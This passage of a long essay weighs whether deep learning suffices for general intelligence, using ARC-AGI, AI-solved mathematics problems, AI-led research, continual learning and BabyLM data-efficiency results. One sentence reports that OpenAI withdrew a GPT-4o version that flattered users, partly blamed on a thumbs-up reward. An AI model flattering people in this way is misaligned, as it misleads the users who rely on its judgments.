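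The results refute the claim that networks trained by gradient descent cannot work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or a short period of exploration. They don't show that these systems are intelligent by Chollet's definition. His formula counts all the relevant experience a system has had, including its training, but the tests measure efficiency only from when the puzzle or game begins. By then, a language model has been trained on far more text than any person could read, and nobody knows how much of that experience contributes to its score. A later section covers what models can learn after training and how much data they need.

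A cleaner experiment would be to freeze a model, publish a new kind of task afterwards, and test the model on it, so that the model could not have been trained on the format. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, could serve as this test if the designers do not select tasks because that model fails them.

Chollet has changed his view of a fair test more than his view of intelligence. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, he argued that a true AGI should not need task-specific help from people, since ordinary people manage without it. In July he accepted general-purpose memory features as legitimate. He co-founded the company Ndea to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that fit a set of examples. That puts him between readings (c) and (d), with deep learning as one necessary part. His foundation wrote in its 2025 review that AGI still needed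 new ideas.

In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will concentrate on an "invention gap", with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. Low scores will still count against models if ordinary people find these tasks easy. But if only inventive people can do them, models could fail without lacking anything that most people have, and by Chollet's criterion that failure would not count against them.

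## Machines doing mathematics and AI research

ARC-AGI-4's designers want tasks that require new ideas, and research mathematics already has many such tasks. If deep learning lacks an essential insight, as pessimists believe, it matters a great deal whether deep learning systems can produce new insights.

Tests with known answers no longer help to decide this question. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose authors know the answers. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left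 43 in Tier 4. Faulty problems may explain a few of the early failures, but not a rise of more than 90 percentage points. However, people had already found the ideas needed to solve all these problems.

### Open problems

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers wrongly suggested that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. The model had only found solutions that other people had already published, The Decoder reported. Less than a year later, AI systems were solving such problems themselves.

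In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a controlled test of this ability. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had complained that many of AI's successes were on obscure questions that could be solved with slight changes to well-known techniques. He made an exception for three famous problems, and called their solution by AI a "watershed moment". For the test, he chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on the site that were still open in August 2026. He picked ones whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

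A model has to prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money, and these brought the total to five.

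| Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| If every subset of *n* whole numbers has a different sum, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2^*n* | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| A graph can be very close to two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| The pairwise sums of *n* numbers have far more than log *n* different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
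| A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Every rational exponent from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate in a certain problem about graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only the second and third rows count towards the official score of 3%. Reaching all five solutions cost more than $220,000 in compute. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed.

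The score probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because the model must also translate its argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

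### One proof in detail

The fourth conjecture in the table, which Erdős and Vera Sós proposed in 1962, has a proof short enough to show the kind of idea the model found. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, if *n* is at least *k*.

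The points can stand for people and the edges for friendships. In a group of ten people, the formula for *k* = 4 gives (4 − 2) × 10/2 = 10. So a group with 11 friendships must contain every tree of four people, including a chain in which each person is friends with the next.

The proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Line the people up in every possible order. For each order, list every friend of the person at the front. Each person comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, and each of the *m* friendships counts once for each friend, so the full list has 2*m*(*n* − 1)! entries. With ten people and 11 friendships, that makes 22 × 9!.
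2. Each entry consists of an order and one friend of the first person. Call it a success if the people from the front of the line up to that friend include the desired tree, with the first person at its root. At most (*k* − 2)*n*! entries are failures. In the example, this limit is 2 × 10!, or 20 × 9!.
3. Since 22 × 9! is more than 20 × 9!, some entries must be successes, so the group contains the tree.

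The hardest part is limiting the failures in the second step, which is done by induction on the size of the tree. For a chain, the induction can start with two people, where every entry is a success because the first person and the listed friend already form a chain. Next, take an entry that succeeds for a chain of three, and suppose the chain is complete before the listed friend's place in the line. Swap that friend with the person at the front. The friend now starts a chain of four, followed by the old chain, so the new entry is a success for four. Repeating the swap restores the original entry, so no two entries lead to the same new one. The method misses at most one entry per order, the one at which the chain of three first becomes complete. Each extra person in the chain therefore adds at most *n*! failures. Trees that branch need a further step.

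Counting in two ways and induction are textbook techniques. The inventive part was choosing what to count, which involved putting the points in order. The conjecture itself does not refer to any order, and many mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 60 years. The proof combines known methods in a new way, with a small new idea. It does not introduce a concept that would change how people think about graphs in general.

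Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but warn that a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed can be enough to solve even a famous problem. They found that the four proofs of the conjecture about prime factors used three distinct arguments, which makes it less likely that the model was recalling one from its training data. Bloom considers the proof in the last row of the table the hardest of the five, and it will take people some time to work out how much of it is new.

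### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an unreleased model that it can. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof describes a vortex that spirals in towards a point, faster and faster, while its total energy stays finite. A smooth external force acts on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

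NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of roughly $6 million to $10 million. The Lean version of the proof compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that mathematicians seemed to agree it was correct. But he said the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, because it doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine.

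It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a closely related problem for almost a year. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his approach than the company has admitted. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. It recognises their priority on the related problem, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. So the result is strong evidence that AI can complete an extremely difficult proof, but weaker evidence that it can find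 a new approach.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, most or all of them apparently by the same model, on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, so the model did not need thousands of agents for each problem.

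The most striking claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had ruled out such points only in a region that gets thinner the further up one looks. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the model produced a claimed proof ruling them out in a strip of constant width. This would not prove the full hypothesis, but a mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) says that a person who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

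Checking has only begun. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives the figure as 127 of 372, or 34%. Even a valid Lean proof may prove the wrong statement if the problem was translated into Lean incorrectly, and as of 10 October nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the translations were faithful.

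Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field and found seven relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable but some to contain serious errors, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the failures have something in common, such as needing a new concept.

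Outsiders can compare at least one of the release's results with a list drawn up in advance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had been resolved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI's model. Bloom had chosen the conjectures before anyone knew which ones AI could solve, so OpenAI could not have picked them to make its model look good.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says the papers contain "clever new ideas". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do all sorts of new things with these ideas once they understand them. If he is right, AI can already produce insights in mathematics, at least when somebody gives it a well-defined problem.

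### Agents doing AI research

Pessimists say an insight about learning or reasoning is missing, though, and finding one would take research on AI. Most figures on how much of this research AI can do come from AI companies' measurements of themselves.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, set the priorities and often have to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

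Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. However, Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI.

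These figures are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. The research would then take 74% of the time, and the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace, AI would have to do at least half of the work instantly. Sarma and colleagues argue that people who plan for a long wait should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. But a given share of the work may not take the same share of the time, and some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

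Independent evidence is much scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

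Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer too harshly. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which solved open problems that GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Even so, the result suggests writing the code and running the experiments were no longer the main obstacle. The agents fell short on something the original authors could recognise but no program could check.

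### Could current methods find their own successor?

Optimists have an argument that works even if pessimists are right that current methods lack something general intelligence requires. Research can discover new principles of learning, so if current systems become good enough at research, they could discover the one that is needed, whether or not they have the missing ability themselves. To lead to general intelligence, deep learning would then need only to be good enough to find its successor.

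Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From AGI to ASI* how such a process could accelerate. AI that speeds up research leads to better and cheaper AI, which speeds up research further. They focus mainly on what happens after machines reach human level, but the loop could start earlier. They think it plausible that a mild form already exists, in which models help produce the training data for the next generation. They also say nobody knows when obstacles would slow the process down.

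Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of three each year, and they attribute this largely to many incremental changes. Current agents seem well suited to finding small improvements that a quick experiment can confirm. But Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments are described in the section on hardware, attributed most of the gain to two changes that helped mainly at large scale. If they are right, agents that find only small improvements will make limited progress, and they would have to find something comparable to the Transformer to go further.

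One result in OpenAI's manuscripts concerns matrix multiplication, the central operation of deep learning. The ordinary method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³, and thezvi's account lists a claimed improvement to about *n*^2.25. For *n* = 1,000, this would reduce a billion steps to about 5.6 million if the formulas gave exact step counts. But they leave out a constant multiplier, which can be enormous, and nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. The result is therefore still a long way from producing a better learning system.

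### Choosing questions and forming concepts

Pessimists reply that carrying out research, or searching for something a computer can check, is different from choosing the questions and forming the concepts. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures only the ability to solve problems. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the intermediate statements to prove on the way to a result is often much harder than proving them. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the historian of computing Rodrigo Ochigame expects mathematicians to concentrate more on setting directions and creating new techniques and definitions.

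Machine-generated work is much more useful when it is easy to check. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt estimates that AI models solved perhaps eight of the problems in an early trial called First Proof, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. A program like Lean can filter out the garbage. In AI research, the only conclusive check on a new learning method may be an expensive training run, because small experiments can miss its value. A company that can afford to test only ten methods would get limited use from an agent that proposes a thousand, if just one of them is excellent.

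This is a good reason to expect AI research to be harder to automate than mathematics, but it does not show that solving problems and forming concepts are sharply separate. The proof about friendships and trees depended on thinking of a useful quantity that nobody had asked about, which is a modest case of forming a concept. Current systems may also be able to choose questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the 372 problems itself, because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question from *Scientific American* about this.

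Better records would help test the pessimists' claim. If OpenAI published the origin of each question, mathematicians could judge whether the model's own questions were worth asking. They could also track whether people start using a definition or technique from an AI proof on unrelated problems, which is the usual sign that a concept is valuable. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research, but these figures don't separate new concepts from calculations.

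For AI research, it would be informative to compare AI's share of the work with the pace of progress. If Claude's share rose to 75% and the pace rose several times over, choosing directions would evidently not be much of a bottleneck. If the pace hardly changed, the pessimists would have a stronger case, though a shortage of chips for experiments could also hold the pace back.

A more direct experiment would be to train a language model only on text from before the Transformer appeared in 2017, then ask it to improve on the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer's advantage is visible at about 10^15 FLOP, so the model could test its ideas with little compute. Keeping every later hint out of the training text would be difficult, and success would show only that AI can make an advance as large as the Transformer. Repeated failure by a model that was otherwise good at mathematics and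 programming would be some of the best possible evidence for the pessimists' view.

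## Learning after training, and learning from few examples

Pessimists most often say that a new idea would have to let systems retain what they learn on the job and learn from a small amount of experience. Some people who built today's systems agree that language models are bad at both. One sign of the first problem is that GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

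### Why the weights stay fixed

A developer could train a language model on every conversation it has, but this would damage what the model already knows. A tiny network shows why. It outputs *w* + *a* on task A and *w* + *b* on task B, so both tasks use the weight *w*. Training on A, where the right answer is 5, has left *w* = 3 and *a* = 2.

Now the developer trains only on B, where the right answer is 1. With *b* = 0 the output is 3, which is 2 too high. The gradient of the squared error is 2 × 2 = 4 for both *w* and *b*, so with a step size of 0.25 each falls by 1. The output on B is now 1, with *w* = 2 and *b* = −1, but the output on A has dropped from 5 to 4. The values *w* = 3 and *b* = −2 would have worked for both tasks, but gradient descent did not find them because no example of B penalised a change in *w*.

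Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The damage can be severe in a large network, where most weights serve many tasks. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, much as DeepMind's Atari agent replayed its past experience. Another is to add a penalty proportional to *F* × (*w* − *w*₀)², where *w*₀ is the weight's old value and *F* measures how much the old tasks depend on that weight. A large enough penalty would keep *w* near 3, so training would change *b* instead. But replaying old examples takes computation, and protecting many weights leaves less capacity to learn anything new.

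Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed after training. They test one set of weights for safety, and the results may not hold once the weights change. A model that learned from all its users could repeat one user's secrets to another, or pick up bad habits that someone taught it on purpose. Giving each user a separate full set of weights would avoid this but make the model much more expensive to run.

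### What Karpathy, Patel and Sutskever said

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results 5 out of 10 (Patel, 2025). He thought the main obstacle was that the models never improved with practice, whereas his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He thought there was a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as well as a person does.

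Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, took a similar view that October in Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*. He compared the information in a model's context to working memory, and the knowledge in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. He suggested that people turn the day's events into lasting knowledge while they sleep. Language models have no such step, so they begin each session where they began the last one. Karpathy thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and guessed that solving them would take about ten years. He also expected the systems of 2035 to be giant networks trained by gradient descent, which is inconsistent with reading (d), that something outside deep learning is needed.

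Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a more basic complaint that November in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and argued that a student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He proposed building a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would know little and learn each job after deployment.

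In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would count as progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes his argument that the companies' own spending shows they don't expect such learning soon. They were paying to train models in advance to use web browsers and Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such things for themselves.

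That inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that trains a model to use Excel can provide that skill to millions of users at once. The training might therefore be profitable even if the model could have learned Excel on the job. A better test is whether a model can learn a firm's internal practices on the job, since no developer can train for those in advance.

### Learning within the context window

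Optimists reply that a model does learn during use, from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. If that text defines an invented word or shows three examples of a new format, the model can usually use the word or follow the format correctly. The weights don't change, but the network stores intermediate numbers as it processes each token and uses them to process later tokens.

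A model stores far more per token in its context than in its weights. Patel worked out the figures for the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights hold about 1.1 trillion bits, or 0.07 bits for each of the roughly 15 trillion training tokens. In context, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Much of that is probably redundant, but the difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a chapter much better when the chapter is in its context.

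Storage also limits how much a model can keep in its context. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take 320 gigabytes for one user. Newer designs store less, and Karpathy pointed to models that use only part of a long context, but keeping years of work this way would still take a lot of storage.

Language models can also struggle to use information in long contexts. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) hid one relevant sentence in a long text and tested models with a question that used different words. For instance, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with 32,000 tokens. The model had the fact and the background knowledge, but in long texts it often failed to connect them when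 no words matched.

Knowledge in the weights can also override the context. Karpathy had written his own method of coordinating eight chips, and coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one, which was common in their training data. His complaint is now dated. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also suggest that learning in context has become much better, but playing the games did not change the model's weights.

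### Written notes and external memory

A model can carry what it learns into the next session by writing it down. Coding agents already do this by compacting a long history into a summary. But Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement the two had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss in *Agentic Context Engineering*. Their agents carried out tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps and kept notes for later tasks. With one existing method, the model rewrote all its notes whenever it updated them. At one point the notes contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without notes.

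They stored lessons as separate entries and added or corrected them one at a time. On agent tasks this beat the other methods by an average of 10.6%. It worked less well when the agent had no reliable sign of whether it had succeeded, because wrong lessons then went into the notes along with the right ones. Notes are also a poor way to store skills that people cannot put into words. This is a bigger problem for playing the saxophone than for programming, but much of what Patel's editors knew about his taste was probably also knowledge they could not put into words.

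### Changing the weights during use

The closest match to Karpathy's description of sleep is *Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote study material about it and trained on that material. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered 33.5% correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47.0% after training with its own material, once reinforcement learning had rewarded it for writing material that improved its answers. But as the model trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined.

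Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tackled that decline in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a network with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. To teach the network a new fact, they changed only the slots it used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. In the small example above, this amounts to changing *b* and leaving *w* alone. The table shows how far the score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell after the network learned the new facts.

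| Method | Fall in score on older knowledge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 89% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 71% |
| Training only the selected memory slots | 11% |

The network learned about as many new facts with the selected slots as with the other methods. The improvement is impressive, though an 11% loss would add up if it happened every month. Isolated facts are also easier to keep apart than skills, because skills rely on much of the same knowledge.

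No frontier developer appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as an individual uses it. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from 2026, still describes language models' weights as frozen once training ends. Companies do let customers pay to train a model further, and they use some conversations to train later versions. In 2025 the coding company Cursor updated its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted, but every user got the same update. Learning from users also has risks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, and partly blamed a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

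One of two optimists who replied to Patel under his June essay had worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. He gave a 50% chance that models would learn flexibly during use by the end of 2028. He expected the first version to be crude, with developers retraining a model on its recent work every week and later every day. He thought automated research would then find a better method. This assumes that AI research speeds up before the problem is solved.

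Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is a different kind of process from human learning. In his view, people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models can do the same, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment. Both weaknesses are matters of degree and were shrinking. This is a good reply to the claim that fixed weights are a barrier in principle, but the amount of experience a model needs is still the harder problem.

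### A child's words and a model's tokens

By about the age of twelve, a child has heard at most about 100 million words, or roughly 23,000 a day. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the usual requirement of language models at 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. Recent models go well beyond that. Meta reported training its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 11.7 trillion words, and

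11.7 trillion / 100 million = 117,000.

A child hearing words at the usual rate would need 1.4 million years to hear that much. The same calculation for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, gives a ratio of 10,500.

The gap extends beyond language to driving. One learner needed 50 hours of supervised practice for a Florida driving licence, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven about 133,000 times as far. That ratio overstates what Waymo's system needed, because the cars keep adding miles long after they have learned to drive.

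Part of the difference comes from how little a model learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning, which Karpathy described as "sucking supervision through a straw". Training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes, whereas a person who has solved a problem can usually say which steps helped.

Sutskever expects value functions to help with this. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well it is going, as one of AlphaGo's networks did. He thinks value functions will make training more efficient, but that a model could learn anything without them, only more slowly, so on his account they are not the missing principle.

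### The BabyLM challenge

If a network could learn language well from 100 million words, the ratio of 117,000 would mostly reflect how much else developers want their models to know. The BabyLM challenge has tested whether a network can do this every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. They may choose their own texts and go through them up to about ten times. They may use another model as a teacher, but its words count towards the limit, and they may not pass its internal numbers to the model they are training. In a new category, entrants divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese.

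In 2025 the organisers limited how many times a model could go over the same text, because teams with more computing power had been doing better by repeating it many more times, which children do not do. They did not limit computation, partly because they doubted that entrants use more of it than a child's brain does.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) contains the latest full set of results, from November 2025. The table compares the best challenge entries with the organisers' baselines, which were mostly the winning methods of earlier years. The language score covers grammar, comprehension and some knowledge of the world. Human-likeness includes whether the words that slow human readers down are also hard for the model.

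| Category | Language: best entry | Language: best baseline | Human-likeness: best entry | Human-likeness: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| 100 million words, with a teacher model | 54.4 | 54.1 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| 100 million words, with pictures (one entry) | 49.0 | 55.8 | −9.3 | 7.6 |

In the main category, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The best new entries generally changed the network or its training objective. The most popular idea, presenting the text in a helpful order, was less effective.

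Results have been best on grammar. The standard test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Some of the 2025 entries were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. *Right Tool, Right Job (2026)* reports top scores on the new leaderboard of 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese as of 6 May 2026, several months before the competition ended.

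The networks have done much worse on knowledge of the world. On a test called EWoK, where guessing also scores 50%, the 2025 entries stayed below 60%. A study of how well such models follow the unwritten rules of conversation, such as saying what is relevant, found them far behind children. So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but little about what the sentences describe. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs (2026)* lists the 2026 tests, which again include world knowledge and keeping track of which objects are in which box.

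### Is the comparison fair?

Evolution has prepared children to learn, so they do not start from nothing. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother minutes after birth. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a clumsy but workable way to give a network a starting point. If he is right, most of the 15.6 trillion tokens should be compared with evolution, and the words a child hears should be compared with what the model sees after pre-training.

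Patel objected that pre-training supplies knowledge, whereas evolution supplies a method of finding it, since the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Karpathy answered that pre-training supplies both, and that networks might do better if developers could remove much of the knowledge and keep the problem-solving. BabyLM's networks have no built-in grammar, and Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first challenge that models can acquire robust rules of language from human-sized amounts of data, though not yet in the way people do. Inherited knowledge of grammar therefore seems less necessary than many linguists once thought.

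Children also see, touch and take part in conversations. By Moravec's figures for the retina, one optic nerve carries about 10 million detections a second. Over twelve years, at 14 waking hours a day, that comes to 2.2 × 10^15 detections, about 140 times the number of tokens used to train Llama 3. Most of this visual data is repetitive, since one second looks much like the next, but it could well supply the everyday knowledge that BabyLM's networks lack.

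Nobody has yet shown this in the challenge. Pictures have not helped, and no entry that used pictures or a teacher model has beaten the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence that the senses don't help, because captioned photographs are very different from handling a cup, and the organisers think the way they supplied the pictures may have held entrants back. But children born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be essential for learning a language from so few words.

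A trained model can pick up a new task in context from only a few examples, just as an adult does, and this is the optimists' remaining reply. But the model needs a lot of data to develop that ability. BabyLM's organisers hoped to test their models by giving instructions and examples, and found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn that way. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the mechanism behind this ability forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 19 to 38 times what a child hears. A way to develop it from less text would be a real advance, and a university could afford to look for one.

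### A missing principle or a different route

Sutskever makes the best argument that deep learning is missing a principle. Evolution could explain why people see and move so well, because those skills mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. It cannot have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming, yet people learn both reliably from modest amounts of practice. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than current models do. He says he has ideas about what it is but cannot discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot judge them. He also accepts that neurons may do more computation than most people think, which would make the method harder to copy.

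The argument is not conclusive. Mathematics may reuse much older abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, and people have spent centuries finding ways to teach it that suit human minds. Better learning can also come from many small refinements. Karpathy recreated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and applied techniques developed over the next 33 years. Together they halved the error rate on the same data without any single breakthrough, though further gains required more data.

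For many skills, models seem able to reach the same ability as people by learning from far more data. A model that needs 100,000 times as much text as a child can still prove theorems that no person had proved, and its developer pays for the training only once. This approach works where data is plentiful or a computer can mark the answers, but not for a rare disease, a new machine or the preferences of one employer, where nobody can supply 100,000 times as many examples.

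Those are also the cases in which a worker has to remember what happened last month, so the two shortcomings are closely connected. A language model already learns quickly in its context, but only temporarily. Training its weights has lasting effects, but it takes far more examples and damages older knowledge. Language models seem to lack a dependable way to turn what they learn in context into lasting knowledge. The experiments with self-written study material and selective memory slots achieve parts of this with gradient descent and fairly familiar components. This gives some reason to expect an answer inside deep learning, under reading (b) or (c). Patel's own example would be a good test of any system said to solve this problem. After six months as his video editor, it should understand his channel and audience as well as a person would after six months in the job.

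## World models, learning from experience and other proposed foundations

Video editing can be done entirely at a keyboard, but many pessimists who would replace language models start from skills that depend on the physical world, where machines are much further behind people. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but could barely see or move as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He explained it, much as Sutskever later did, by evolution having had much longer to refine perception and movement than abstract reasoning. In his view, abstract reasoning only seems difficult because people are not yet very good at it.

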